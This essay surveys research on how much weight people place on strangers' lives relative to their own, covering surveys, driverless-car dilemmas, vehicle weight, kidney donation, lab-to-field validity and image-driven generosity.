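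The researchers compared how much spending money respondents would trade for an improvement in each of the other features when choosing for themselves and when choosing for others. The amounts did not differ significantly for physical health, emotional problems, loneliness or neighbourhood safety, but they did for housing and employment. Respondents considered caring for a sick or disabled relative the worst employment status for themselves, but not working the worst for others. A carer who retires is therefore better off according to the personal answers but worse off according to the social ones.

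If people contradict themselves in this way about what counts as a gain, no single w can describe how they value gains. The agreement in their answers about health is more encouraging for questions about survival, although neither length of life nor the chance of survival was among the features. Some of the agreement may come from people answering the social survey with their own lives in mind. When Wickramasekera and colleagues tested a draft on six people, they couldn't tell whether the testers were doing this, and they added reminders to the final version. The two surveys can't provide an estimate of w, because nobody had to choose between themselves and others, and a complete egoist and a complete altruist could therefore give identical answers to both.

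### Cars that would sacrifice their passengers

A driverless car about to hit several pedestrians might be able to save them by swerving in a way that kills its passenger. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports six online surveys that asked Americans about such cases. In the first, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, the number of pedestrians varied from 1 to 100. 23% of participants approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, and approval rose with the number saved.

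Participants were less keen to own such a car. In the third survey, they rated how likely they were to buy a car that protects its passengers at all costs and one that minimises deaths, on a scale up to 100. The medians were 50 and 19 respectively when minimising deaths would mean sacrificing the participant and a family member. In the fourth, participants divided 100 points between different ways of programming cars. The car that would kill its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality, 50 as a car for other people, and 33 as a car for themselves. In the sixth, participants were less likely to buy a car if the government required cars to minimise deaths, with a median likelihood of 21, compared with 59 without government regulation.

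Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because people want everyone else to have the car they don't want themselves. Their participants may have been sincere in both answers. Someone travelling alone who picks the protective car over one that would save ten pedestrians has a w below 0.1 for each pedestrian, but can still believe that a better person would choose differently. The purchase ratings don't give us a w, because they also reflect doubts about owning a driverless car at all, and because in the third survey a relative's life was at stake as well as the participant's own.

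All of the deaths in these scenarios were certain. It would help to vary the risks to the passenger and the pedestrians separately. Making the whole dilemma less likely would reduce both risks in proportion, so it would not change what an expected-utility maximiser prefers. Bonnefon and colleagues mention a car that could avoid a motorcycle by hitting a wall, where the passenger is more likely to survive hitting the wall than the rider is to survive a collision with the car. If hitting the wall gives the passenger a 5% chance of dying and spares the rider a 50% chance, a passenger with a w above 0.1 should want the car to hit the wall. Repeating the question while changing the 5% in steps would produce a price list.

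Later work has moved towards risks of this kind. In *The Risk Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Sebastian Krügel and Matthias Uhl asked a representative sample of Germans how driverless cars should behave in everyday traffic, where each manoeuvre shifts some risk from one road user to another. Participants were willing to take on some risk to benefit others, and Krügel and Uhl suggest that the social dilemma may be milder when risks replace certain deaths. However, accepting a small risk for a larger benefit to others sets only a lower bound on w, and that bound is low if the benefit is much larger than the risk.

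### Compromises about soldiers and civilians

Most moral dilemmas in psychology offer two extreme options, so they can't show whether people would accept something in between. *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues, 2022) uses a dilemma that includes intermediate options. A country that is certain to win a war can end it sooner by bombing the enemy's civilians, which saves soldiers on both sides. In one example, 6 million soldiers will die without bombing, and every four civilians killed save about six soldiers. Participants picked the combination of civilian and soldier deaths that felt morally right to them.

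Each of the 1,745 American participants answered 21 such questions in two versions of the story. The number of soldiers saved per civilian killed ranged from 1.17 to 7. In the baseline version, the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts. The second version was the same except that either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered.

| | Civilians supported the war | Baseline | Soldiers volunteered |
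|---|---|---|---|
| Chose a compromise at least once | 57% | 64% | 47% |
| Always saved the most lives | 29% | 17% | 10% |
| Never sacrificed a civilian | 9% | 14% | 36% |
| Switched between the two extremes | 5% | 6% | 8% |
| Value of a civilian, in soldiers | 0.98 | 1.25 | 2.09 |

The last row applies when equal numbers of soldiers and civilians survive. It comes from the constant-elasticity function, which Guzmán and colleagues fitted to the average answers. In the example with 6 million soldiers, under the baseline function, the country would kill about half of the 4 million civilians at risk and save about half of the soldiers.

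In at least one version, 71% of participants compromised. Depending on the version, between 71% and 78% of participants were fully consistent, never violating GARP, compared with about 1% of simulated people who answered at random. Among those who compromised, about six in ten had no violations. Guzmán and colleagues conclude that the mind weighs conflicting values and picks the best available balance. This conclusion contradicts an influential theory, associated with the psychologist Joshua Greene, in which an emotional rule against harming people cannot be traded off against other values.

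The evidence for weighing is good, but consistency alone doesn't prove it. Someone who always killed half of the civilians to save half of the soldiers would satisfy GARP, apart from rounding effects, because these choices maximise the number of surviving civilians multiplied by the number of surviving soldiers. This is a counterexample to Guzmán and colleagues' argument that no inflexible rule could produce consistent compromises. A person following this rule could ignore how many soldiers each civilian's death would save. The participants as a group saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian killed saved more of them, so they didn't ignore it. We don't know how many individuals used something close to the halfway rule.

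Filippin and Mantovani (2025), in *Moral preferences over health-wealth trade-offs*, asked 2,490 people in Italy, the UK and the US to choose between pandemic scenarios with different numbers of deaths and lost jobs. Their fitted model implies that people would rather have a lot of one harm than a moderate amount of both. This apparent preference against compromise surprised the researchers. Each question offered only two scenarios, so participants couldn't pick a middle option as they could in the war dilemma. People may also feel differently about balancing deaths against jobs than about balancing deaths in one group against deaths in another.

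Neither study gives a value for w, but the war dilemma shows that ordinary respondents can make graded trade-offs between lives and repeat them consistently, at least when they see the numbers side by side.

### When the numbers barely matter

People are much less reliable when judging small risks. *Measuring value tradeoffs* (Baron, 2000) describes a study by Jones-Lee, Loomes and Philips in which people would pay only 20% more for a car safety device that reduced their risk of injury by 12 in 100,000 than for one that reduced it by 4 in 100,000. If the smaller reduction is worth $100 to them and the larger $120, they pay $25 for each 1 in 100,000 of risk removed by the first device and $10 for each removed by the second. For even smaller reductions, the price per unit of risk could rise without limit.

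This can badly distort an estimate of w. Suppose Ruth cares about a stranger exactly as much as herself, and would pay $100 for the smaller reduction and $120 for the larger, whoever receives it. If a researcher asks about the smaller reduction for Ruth and the larger one for the stranger, her w appears to be 10/25, or 0.4. If the researcher swaps the two reductions, it appears to be 2.5. The researcher gets the correct value, 1, only by asking about equal reductions.

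The survival quiz's graded trade compares an 80-point gain with a loss of 0.001 of a point. In Baron's example, cutting the risk reduction to a third lowers its value to five-sixths. If the same pattern held from 80 points down to 0.001, which is a long extrapolation, the smaller change would seem about 15% as important as the larger one, instead of 1/80,000. Readers would then refuse the trade if their w was above about 6.5, rather than above 80,000. This mistake is the opposite of reading 9.999% as 10%, and an experimenter who sees only the answer can't tell how much either mistake affected it.

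The range of prices offered also matters. Zawadzki and colleagues randomly gave respondents one of three sets of prices for their imaginary drugs, from 50–300 zloty a year to 200–1,200. The average value of a statistical life differed by up to about 25% between the sets, though not always significantly. They also found that willingness to pay rose less than proportionally with the number of deaths prevented, and found no strong evidence that seeing all the prices in advance changed people's answers. For w, the effect of the price range may partly cancel out if the questions about oneself and about others use the same prices. If it raised only the answer about others by 25%, a w of 0.6 would become 0.75.

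People often judge a change as a proportion of some total. In an example from Tversky and Kahneman, most people would drive 20 minutes to save $5 on a $15 calculator, but few would do so for a $125 jacket. Baron found a similar effect with illness. People were less willing to pay for insurance that would cure a fixed number of patients when more patients would remain uncured. A respondent might therefore mind a loss of 5 points more when the others' chance of survival starts at 10% than when it starts at 90%. The war dilemma may involve the same habit, since participants saved about the same proportion of soldiers whether few or many were at risk. The constant-elasticity function predicts this, but so does the idea that people think in proportions and ignore the millions.

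Some methods reduce these problems. Baron reports that people respond more to quantities when they name two changes that balance each other than when they rate how important each attribute is, which favours asking for indifference points. Another method is to show respondents where their answers conflict and let them decide what to change. When Baron and co-authors tried this with judgements about health, the respondents had no serious objections, and the corrected answers agreed better across different kinds of question.

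### Refusing to trade

Some people refuse every trade. Psychologists call a value "protected" or "sacred" if someone gives it absolute priority. The 14% of participants who never sacrificed a civilian in the baseline war dilemma may hold such a value, but they were never offered more than seven soldiers per civilian and might have accepted a hundred.

Refusals also depended on whether the soldiers were volunteers or conscripts. When the soldiers had volunteered, 36% of participants never sacrificed a civilian. An absolute rule against bombing civilians should apply in both cases, so at least some of these refusals must have involved weighing the soldiers' claims to protection. A refusal in a survey can also be a protest against the question, or an attempt to avoid appearing willing to trade lives.

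How a researcher handles refusals can change the result. Suppose 15 of 100 respondents refuse every offer and the rest have measurable weights. Dropping the 15 removes the people who may have the highest w and lowers the average. Including them makes it impossible to calculate an average, since their weights have no known upper limit. The researcher can still calculate the median, which only requires knowing that their weights are higher than most other people's. Raising the offers would show that some of the refusals come from a high but finite w.

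### Hypothetical and real choices

Filippin and Mantovani warn that people may give deaths more weight in a hypothetical choice than in a real one, and they advise against treating their estimated weights as exact. Nobody can test this directly with human deaths, but two experiments have compared hypothetical and real decisions about lesser harms.

In *What We Say and What We Do* (2012), Oriel FeldmanHall and colleagues had participants choose between keeping money and sparing another person painful electric shocks. People who made the decision for real kept far more of the money than people who only imagined it. In a second experiment, people in the hypothetical version got more detail and their answers moved closer to the real choices, so part of the gap came from what the bare scenario left out, such as how much money was at stake. The experiment shows that a short hypothetical question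 can make people look much more altruistic than they are when they can profit from harm. It didn't measure how much they would have paid to avoid the same shocks themselves, so it doesn't show that they are selfish. When Crockett and colleagues made that comparison with real shocks, they found an average w above 1.

Dries Bostyn and colleagues, in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (2018), told participants that five mice were about to receive a painful shock, and that pressing a button would send the shock to a single mouse instead. The shock was fake, but the participants didn't know this. People who only imagined the situation were twice as likely to leave the five mice to be shocked as people who faced it. Participants' answers to standard dilemmas about human deaths also didn't predict what they did with the mice. This is limited evidence against the dilemmas, because a single yes-or-no decision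 is a noisy measure of anyone's values, and people may think differently about shocking a mouse and killing a human being. Still, the difference between the imagined and real versions suggests that hypothetical questions exaggerate people's reluctance to cause harm, so refusals like those in the war dilemma may be less common in practice. The participants had nothing of their own to gain or lose, so the experiment doesn't show whether hypothetical questions also exaggerate how much people would sacrifice for others.

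## Real decisions that affect other people's safety

The choices described so far were hypothetical or risked nothing worse than lost money or a painful shock. Outside the laboratory, people make real decisions that change somebody else's chance of dying. These decisions avoid the main weakness of surveys, but nobody designed them to measure w. The person deciding may not know the terms of the trade, or may want something other than safety.

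### Heavy vehicles

In a collision, a heavy vehicle protects the people inside it but does more damage to everyone else. Buying one can therefore resemble accepting an offer in the survival quiz, which implies that w is less than g/l, where g is the buyer's gain in safety and l is other people's loss. This inference holds only if the buyer knew both figures and bought the vehicle for safety.

*The "Arms Race" on American Roads* (White, 2004) estimates that for each fatal crash that the occupants of large vehicles avoid, at least 4.3 additional fatal crashes involve other people. A well-informed buyer who only wanted protection would therefore value a stranger's life at less than a quarter of her own (g/l of at most 0.23). The Economist calculated in 2024 that the heaviest 1% of American SUVs and trucks killed more than a dozen people in other vehicles for each life they saved, which would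 lower the limit to about 0.08.

These ratios are sensitive to how researchers calculate them. In an earlier working paper, White (2002) estimated that replacing all SUVs with cars would prevent 796 fatal crashes a year involving other people and cause 1,819 among the former SUV occupants. That makes g/l 2.3, so somebody who valued strangers twice as much as herself could still buy an SUV. But the calculation assumes 4,167,000 crashes a year involving SUVs, while a footnote in the paper gives 580,000. Using the footnote's figure reduces g/l to about 0.29. The estimate of how well SUVs protect their occupants in two-vehicle crashes also relies on a sample with only 16 fatal crashes.

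Anderson and Auffhammer (2014), in *Pounds That Kill*, found that being hit by a vehicle 1,000 pounds heavier raises the risk of death by 40–50%. The 2011 version draws on police reports from eight states, covering 4.8 million vehicles in two-vehicle collisions. In its simplest model, an extra 1,000 pounds raised the chance of a death in the other vehicle by 0.09 percentage points and lowered it in the heavier one by 0.05. After adjusting for the drivers' characteristics, both figures were about 0.10. Almost all of the change in the protective effect came from adjusting for age, because older people tend to drive heavier vehicles and are more likely to die in a crash, which hides some of the protection that weight provides.

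| What the calculation counts | Upper limit on w |
|---|---|
| Fatal crashes, large vehicles compared with cars (White, 2004) | 0.23 |
| Deaths per extra 1,000 pounds, ignoring driver characteristics (Anderson and Auffhammer) | 0.56 |
| Deaths per extra 1,000 pounds, allowing for driver characteristics (Anderson and Auffhammer) | 1.0 |
| Serious injuries per extra 1,000 pounds (Anderson and Auffhammer) | 1.3 |

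White's limit is lower partly because she included pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, whom a buyer endangers without gaining any protection from them. Anderson and Auffhammer considered only what happens once two vehicles collide, but they cite estimates that light trucks (pickups, SUVs and minivans) have 13% to 45% more collisions with other vehicles than cars do. Suppose a collision carries a 0.23% risk of death for each side, and a heavier vehicle changes this to 0.13% for its own occupants and 0.34% for the others. The limit on w is then 0.91, but it falls to 0.54 if the heavier vehicle also has 13% more collisions, and to 0.16 if it has 45% more. Some of the extra collisions may happen because careless drivers choose light trucks, though, and a careful buyer wouldn't cause those.

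### What the buyer knew and wanted

White's 2004 estimates imply that driving a light truck instead of a car carries a chance of about 3 to 9 in 100,000 a year of killing someone outside it who would otherwise have survived. Buyers are unlikely to know this. Sindy Li, an economist at the research organisation IDinsight, points out that studies of real choices about safety assume people have correct beliefs about risk, which researchers often can't check. A buyer who thinks the harm to others is half its true size could have a w of up to 0.46 instead of 0.23.

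Even a buyer who followed the research might have made a larger mistake. In 2001 Coate and VanderHoff argued from state-level data that additional SUVs and light trucks had reduced traffic deaths. White objected that seat belts, airbags and other safety measures had spread over the same period and might explain the fall. A buyer who believed Coate and VanderHoff could have thought her truck made the roads safer for everyone, and her purchase would then set no upper limit on her w.

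Buyers also want space, towing capacity or a better view of the road. To see how much this matters, take a truck that lowers the buyer's annual risk of death by 10 in a million and raises other people's by 43 in a million, in line with White's ratio. If the buyer values her own statistical life at $5.8 million, the figure the US Department of Transportation used in 2008, her added safety is worth $58 a year to her. At the same value per life, the others lose $249 a year.

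If safety is the only difference between the truck and a car, buying the truck implies a w below 58/249, or 0.23. If the truck's other advantages are worth $200 a year to the buyer after fuel costs, the limit rises to 258/249, just above 1. If it has no other advantages and costs her $50 a year more, the limit falls to 8/249, or 0.03. So depending on the truck's other advantages and costs, the same purchase could be consistent with caring about strangers as much as herself, or could imply that she hardly cares about them at all. We learn even less from someone who buys a small car, because small cars are usually cheaper and easier to park.

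Many buyers are also protecting their families. A parent who accepts a risk to strangers in order to protect three children is weighing the strangers' safety against her children's as well as her own. Her w for a stranger relative to her own life alone could be much higher than g/l suggests.

The trade also depends on what other people drive. White's working paper gives the example of a town where a crash costs $15 if both vehicles are light, $25 if one is heavy and $10 if both are heavy. Suppose that the people in the light vehicle bear $22 of the cost in the mixed case, and that two similar vehicles share it equally. In a town of light vehicles, switching to a heavy one saves the driver $4.50 per crash and costs the other side $14.50, so the limit on w is 0.31. If everybody else already drives a heavy vehicle, switching saves her $17 and costs the other side $2, so the limit is 8.5. The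 numbers are invented, but Anderson and Auffhammer did find that extra weight adds less to the other side's risk when the other vehicle is heavier. Someone who buys a heavy vehicle after most others have done so may therefore be mostly protecting herself.

### Giving a kidney to a stranger

A person who gives a kidney to a stranger makes the opposite trade, accepting a small risk so that somebody else can gain a lot. This implies that w is at least the donor's loss divided by the recipient's gain.

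The risk of dying from the operation is now very low. Allan Massie and colleagues reported in JAMA in 2024 that about 0.9 in 10,000 American donors died within 90 days in the decade to 2022. The rate was about 3 in 10,000 for donors between 1994 and 2009. The longer-term risk of kidney failure is larger. In 2014 Abimereki Muzaale and colleagues estimated that 90 in 10,000 donors would develop it during their lives, compared with 14 in 10,000 equally healthy people who kept both kidneys.

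Suppose a transplant raises the recipient's chance of surviving the next ten years by 20 percentage points. If the donor considers only her 0.009-point risk of dying from the operation, donating implies a w above 0.009/20, or about 0.0005. If she also regards kidney failure as half as bad as death, which adds 0.38 points to her loss, and the pain and weeks of recovery as equal to a 1-point risk of death, the minimum w rises to about 0.07. That is still far below the average w of 0.41 that money experiments found for people who are ahead. By this calculation, donating a kidney doesn't require an unusually high w, although many donors may have one.

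Yet only a few hundred Americans a year donate a kidney to a stranger. Many people have never considered donating, some would fail the medical tests, and others dread surgery much more than the calculation assumes or want to keep a spare kidney for a relative. So we can't conclude that everybody who doesn't donate has a w below 0.07.

Donors are also a selected group, because they volunteer and hospitals accept only those who pass medical and psychological checks. The medical checks have a large effect. Muzaale and colleagues put the lifetime risk of kidney failure in the unscreened population at 326 per 10,000, more than three times the risk for donors, even though donating raises a person's risk. An ordinary person therefore can't use the figures for donors to judge how dangerous donating would be for them.

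Donors may also differ psychologically. Kruti Vekaria and colleagues reported in 2017 that people who had given a kidney to a stranger were more generous towards socially distant people, in laboratory choices about money, than a comparison group was. This suggests that such choices can partly reflect people's willingness to make real sacrifices. But the donors made these choices after donating, which may have changed how they saw themselves or how they thought they should answer.

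### From the laboratory to everyday conduct

A better test is to measure people's choices first and see whether they predict later behaviour. Campos-Mercade, Meier and colleagues (2021), in *Prosociality predicts health behaviors during the COVID-19 pandemic*, did this using choices with real rewards, in which people could benefit by putting others at risk. A large majority were very reluctant to do so. Those who were more reluctant were also more likely to keep their distance from others during the pandemic, stay at home when ill and buy face masks. The researchers collected the data on these health behaviours in a separate study that appeared unrelated. Choices made two years before the pandemic also predicted the behaviours.

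Staying at home when ill is the most informative of the three behaviours, because somebody who is already ill has less to gain from avoiding others. Keeping one's distance also protects oneself, so a purely selfish person might do it. For the same reason, calculating w from any of the three requires an estimate of how much people thought they were protecting themselves.

Campos-Mercade, Ek and colleagues (2025), in *Social Preferences and Environmental Externalities*, linked the choices of 3,718 people to official records of household waste. Most participants gave up substantial gains to avoid harming others. Participants who were more willing to do this threw away less unsorted waste and sorted more of their waste. They also reported keeping their homes cooler, flying less and buying more environmentally friendly products. The waste records are stronger evidence because they don't rely on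 self-reports, but they cover whole households, so other members' habits probably obscure the link.

Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez (2019), in *On the external validity of social preference games*, found much less evidence that games predict behaviour outside the laboratory. According to the working paper version, 363 people came to a London laboratory on three days in one week. On the second day they played seven standard games, including dictator games. On the third day, each person left the laboratory with £30 in cash and met a research assistant who asked for one of five things: help with carrying boxes, the use of a phone, or a donation to a children's charity, an environmental charity or the laboratory itself. Of the 48 correlations between decisions in the games and behaviour outside, only one was statistically significant, fewer than the two or three expected by chance.

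Some of these tests had little chance of detecting a correlation. Between 44 and 73 people faced each situation, and 88% of the people the assistant asked to carry boxes agreed, which left little variation to predict. With 50 people, a true correlation of 0.14 would reach statistical significance only about one time in six. But small samples don't fully explain the results, since combining the three requests for money gave 180 people and still no significant correlation.

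*Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023) reports that the average correlation between laboratory and field behaviour was 0.14 in the 2019 paper's review of earlier studies. About 40% of the correlations in that review were significant. A correlation of 0.14 means that the laboratory measure accounts for about 2% of the variation in people's behaviour outside the laboratory.

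### Why the results differ

The studies may disagree less than they seem to. A correlation of about 0.03 is statistically significant in a sample of 3,718 people, but in a sample of 50 it must be about 0.28. A laboratory measure whose true correlation with behaviour is 0.14 could therefore significantly predict that behaviour in a large study but not in a small one.

How well a laboratory measure predicts real behaviour also depends on which behaviour the researchers recorded. Whether somebody lends a phone on one occasion depends on their mood, how rushed they are and how much they trust the person asking. Household waste reflects many small decisions, so such passing influences partly cancel out. If a laboratory measure had a correlation of 0.14 with each of ten actions, and the actions had correlations of 0.2 with each other, the measure's correlation with their total would be about 0.26.

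Campos-Mercade and colleagues also used tasks that were closer to the behaviour they wanted to predict. People who go out with an infection put others at risk for their own benefit, as do participants who put others at risk for a reward. Dividing £10 with a fellow student is less like helping someone carry boxes. Wang and Navarro-Martinez tested how much such similarity matters by making the dictator game, step by step, more like a real request for a charity donation.

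What students gave in an ordinary dictator game had a correlation of 0.21 with what they later gave to a charity collector on campus. Replacing the other student with a charity didn't raise the correlation. It rose by 0.40 when participants also had to earn the money first, and reached 0.65 when they made the decision face to face with somebody. The largest increase therefore came from changing whose money people felt they were giving away. Someone who is generous with an experimenter's money may be much less generous with wages.

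The most realistic game did not predict another kind of generosity. Wang and Navarro-Martinez later emailed the students about volunteering and recorded whether they looked at the opportunities and showed interest. The game's correlation with this measure was 0.03. Interest in volunteering was a weak measure of concern for others, since looking at a website takes almost no effort and more than 60% of students never clicked the link. But donating and interest in volunteering also had a correlation of only 0.02 with each other, among 366 people. If a general concern for others were the only thing the two had in common, and it had a correlation of 0.65 with donating, its correlation with interest in volunteering could be only about 0.03. The game that predicted donations so well may have measured how people respond to a collector rather than how much they care about others in general.

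Clear rules may also weaken the link between people's values and their conduct. *The prosocial phenotype and cooperative health protective behaviors* (2025) examines the hypothesis that the effect of prosocial preferences on everyday precautions depends on how clear the official guidelines are. If everyone must stay home, an egoist and an altruist may behave alike, and researchers can't infer from their behavior how each weighs their own interests against other people's.

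Even a high correlation would not confirm the value of w. If a laboratory task made everyone's w look ten times as high as it is, the task would still rank people correctly and predict who sorts their waste. To check the value itself, researchers would need data on real decisions, including what the people making them believed they and others stood to gain or lose. Car purchases and kidney donations have the right stakes, but the published figures on them don't include those beliefs.

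## How reputation and self-image distort the choices

A choice with real consequences can overstate w if the person also cares how it looks. Someone who gives up €100 to help a stranger may do so partly for the sake of their reputation, so attributing the whole €100 to concern for the stranger would overestimate w. The person who wrote the survival quiz worried that people would hide their self-interest for fear of disapproval, and some preferences do seem hard to admit to. Another user of the same forum later described wanting advanced AI to arrive at the last moment that could still save them and those close to them from dying. They thought people had reacted with suspicion or hostility the few times they had said so in person, so they set up an anonymous poll to find out whether others secretly agreed.

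Anonymity stops others from judging people by their choices, but people also want to think well of themselves. Bénabou and Henkel (2025) explain in *Identity as Self-Image* that people know their own values imperfectly and partly infer them from what they have done. A generous act can therefore reassure them even if nobody else hears of it. When the stakes are real, they must give something up for this reassurance, and how much depends on how the experimenter asks the question.

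### What a good image is worth

Bénabou, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Moral Preferences under Image Concerns*, model a person who can do a good deed at a cost. The person's utility is

$$(ve - c)\,a + \mu\,\hat{v}(a)$$

where a is 1 if they do the deed and 0 if they don't, e is the benefit to others, and c is the personal cost. v is how much the person cares about the benefit, so it plays the role of w. The last term is the image payoff: $\hat{v}(a)$ is what an observer would guess v to be after seeing the choice, and μ is how much the person cares about that guess. For self-image, the observer is the person's later self, who remembers the deed but not the feelings behind it.

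In this example, half the people are like Clara and half are like Tom. If image didn't matter, Clara would give up as much as €120 for a certain good deed, and Tom as much as €40. We can set e to 1 and measure v in euros. An observer who can't tell the two kinds of people apart guesses the average, €80.

Suppose first that image matters only a little, with μ = 0.15, and the experimenter asks only whether Tom would do the deed at a cost of €45. If everyone else says yes, refusing would mark Tom as the less caring type and lower the observer's guess from 80 to 40. Avoiding this is worth 0.15 × 40, or €6, to him. The deed costs only €5 more than he thinks it is worth, so he says yes. An observer who ignores image concludes that he values the deed at €45 or more.

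Now suppose the experimenter uses a price list running from €0 to €200, with every price equally likely to count. To pass for Clara, Tom has to turn down every price up to €120. The price that counts has a 40% chance of falling between €40 and €120, in which case he loses €40 on average, so his expected loss is €16. Passing for Clara is worth only €12 to him (0.15 × 80), so he answers truthfully, and so does Clara. When image concern is weak, the single choice inflates giving more than the list does, because Tom can look like Clara for a few euros in the single choice but has to copy all her answers on the list.

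With strong image concern, such as μ = 2, the order reverses. If Tom turns down every price on the list, he has an 80% chance of losing money, with an average loss of €80, so his expected loss is €64. He refuses every price because the observer then takes him for average instead of uncaring, which is worth €80 to him. In a single choice, turning down €160 would cost him €120 more than the deed is worth to him, and that loss is certain. If everyone like Tom did this, each would gain only €80 in image, so in the model only a third of them do. The list makes looking good cheaper because Tom may never have to give up the high amounts he turns down.

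| Image concern (μ) | Single choice: Tom always gives up to | Single choice: Clara gives up to | Price list: Tom gives up to | Price list: Clara gives up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | €40 | €120 | €40 | €120 |
| 0.15 | €46 | €126 | €40 | €120 |
| 0.5 | €60 | €140 | €40 | €166 |
| 2 | €120 | €200 | €200 | €200 |

In the third row, Clara has to exaggerate on the price list. If she stated her true €120, Tom would find it worth copying her, so she states a higher price that he won't match. The list therefore overstates w for the person who cares more.

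The result for weak image concern depends on the gap between Tom and Clara. If people's values are instead spread evenly from €0 to €160 and μ is 0.1, a single choice raises the most that each person will pay by €8, but a price list raises it by nearly €20 for most people. The list has a larger effect because anyone can appear slightly more caring by turning down one more price, which costs almost nothing in expectation. So an experimenter who expects weak image concern can't assume that a price list will be more accurate than a single choice.

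### One hundred euros or a stranger's life

Bénabou and colleagues tested the model on 697 people in Bonn. Participants could take money for themselves or have the experimenters give €350 to a charity that treats tuberculosis in India. The donation would pay to treat five patients, and the researchers calculated that this would save one life on average. Some participants made a single choice between the donation and €100. Others filled in a price list that ran from €0 to €200 in steps of €10. The experimenters carried out the choices of one randomly chosen pair in each session.

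In the low-visibility version, a participant who knew nothing about the choices handed out the payments in sealed envelopes, so not even the experimenters could link a decision to a person. However, each participant's choice was shown on screen to one anonymous partner. In the high-visibility version, participants knew beforehand that they would have to read their choice aloud to a committee of three, who would rate how prosocial it was. The table shows how many people chose the donation over €100.

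| | Single choice | Price list |
|---|---|---|
| Low visibility | 59% | 48% |
| High visibility | 63% | 72% |

The order of the two methods reverses, as the model predicts, but the difference between them is not significant at the 5% level under either low visibility (p = 0.065) or high visibility (p = 0.070). The evidence is stronger that visibility matters more on a price list. It raised the share choosing the donation by 24 percentage points on the list and by only 4 points in the single choice, a rise that could easily be chance. The difference between these two effects is significant at the 1% level.

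People might answer price lists differently from single questions, whatever the subject. To check this, the researchers offered 366 other people a voucher for the university's online shop instead of a donation. About 30% chose the voucher over €10 on a price list and 25% did in a single choice, which is not a significant difference.

The researchers describe the experiment as a proof of concept, which seems right, since they compared the two methods at only one price. The 2024 version is also still a working paper, following a discussion paper by Bénabou, Falk and colleagues (2023). But even if the reversal were due to chance, the large effect of visibility on the price list would be a problem for measuring w. With low visibility, fewer than half of the participants turned down €100, so the median value they appeared to place on the donation was below €100. With high visibility, it was between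 €100 and €200, although nothing about the patients in India had changed.

### When no price seems high enough

At a μ of 2, Tom turns down every price on the list, so his answers match those of someone who gives the stranger absolute priority, even though he values the deed at only €40. Extending the list wouldn't necessarily reveal the difference. Suppose it went up to a million euros, but high prices were so rare that the average was €100. Turning down everything would then cost Tom less than €100 on average, and he would do it for any image payoff above that. An experimenter could learn more by offering him a large sum for certain, but few research budgets allow that.

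In Bonn, 26% of participants given the price list chose the donation over €200, the highest amount offered, when visibility was low, and 44% did when it was high. Bénabou and colleagues treat the 26% as an upper limit on the share of people who would refuse any price. The true share could be much lower, since some of these people might have accepted €300, and others may have wanted to impress their anonymous partner or themselves.

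This design couldn't measure a very high price for a life, because someone who cares only about saving lives should accept any offer above €350. She could make the same donation herself and keep the rest. Turning down €200 is also a weak sign of concern for others by the standards of the survival quiz. If a participant would pay for her own safety at a rate of €5 million per statistical life, valuing a stranger's life at €200 gives a w of 0.00004. Participants who seemed unwilling to trade a life for any amount of money therefore showed only that their w was at least 0.00004.

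### Excuses

If people are generous partly for their image, they should become less generous when they have an excuse. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2006) tested this in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, using a dictator game with two options. According to *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, the chooser could take $6 and leave another person $1, or take $5 and leave the other person $5. Most people chose the equal split, which cost them $1 and gave the other person $4 more. This implies an average w of at least 0.25.

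In another version, participants could avoid finding out how their choice affected the other person. Suppose that taking $6 leaves the other person either $1 or $5, with equal chances, and taking $5 leaves them the other of those two amounts. One click shows which case applies. Someone with a w of 0.5 should click. If she doesn't, her best choice is the $6, which is worth 6 + 0.5 × 3, or 7.5, to her on average. If she clicks, she can take whichever amount leaves the other person $5. That is worth 7.5 to her when she takes $5 and 8.5 when she takes $6, an average of 8. Anyone whose w is high enough to choose the equal split in the open version should therefore want to know, since the information is free.

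Many participants chose not to know which case applied, and fewer of them behaved fairly. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment on the experiment, confirmed this while controlling for other explanations. They used a double-blind design, which makes it unlikely that people were only trying to impress the experimenter. In another experiment, which Bénabou and colleagues cite, people decided in advance what they would do in each case. They were then more willing to find out which case applied, since not knowing no longer gave them an excuse.

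Sharing responsibility had a similar effect. When two people chose together and the selfish outcome required both to pick it, each was much more likely to pick it than someone choosing alone. One person's choice matters only if the other picks the selfish option, so her gain and the harm to the third party become less likely in the same proportion. A person with a fixed w should therefore choose as she would alone, leaving aside any concern for the other chooser's money. Dana, Weber and Kuang conclude that many people in the ordinary version are fair mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to others or to themselves.

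People can also use risk as an excuse for selfishness. In *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving*, Exley (2016) had participants value risky payments to themselves and to a charity. They treated the two kinds of risk very similarly unless they had to choose between money for themselves and money for the charity, in which case they used the risk to the charity's payment as a reason not to give.

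Suppose a donor values a certain $10 for a charity as much as $5 for herself, which implies a w of 0.5. Asked only about the charity, she considers a 50% chance of $10 as good as a certain $4, so the gamble should be worth $2 of her own money. If she says it is worth only $1, that implies a w of 0.25. An observer can't tell from these answers which w is closer to her real concern. It may be the lower one, because the risk gave her an excuse that relieved the pressure to look generous. Or she may care at the higher rate and have used the excuse to talk herself out of it.

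In every question of the survival quiz, the others have at most a 25% chance of surviving whatever the reader chooses, so a reader who puts himself first can excuse his choice by telling himself that they would probably have died anyway. His answers might therefore show a lower w than choices between certain outcomes would.

### Guilt and pride

Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024) argue in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* that making a choice can itself produce guilt or pride, so removing every audience and every excuse wouldn't be enough to measure w. In their example, taken from Kőszegi and Rabin, a woman again called Norma always splits money equally with a friend because she would feel responsible for leaving the friend with nothing. We would infer from her choices a w of about 1 at an equal split, but she wishes somebody else would take the decision away from her and give her all the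 money.

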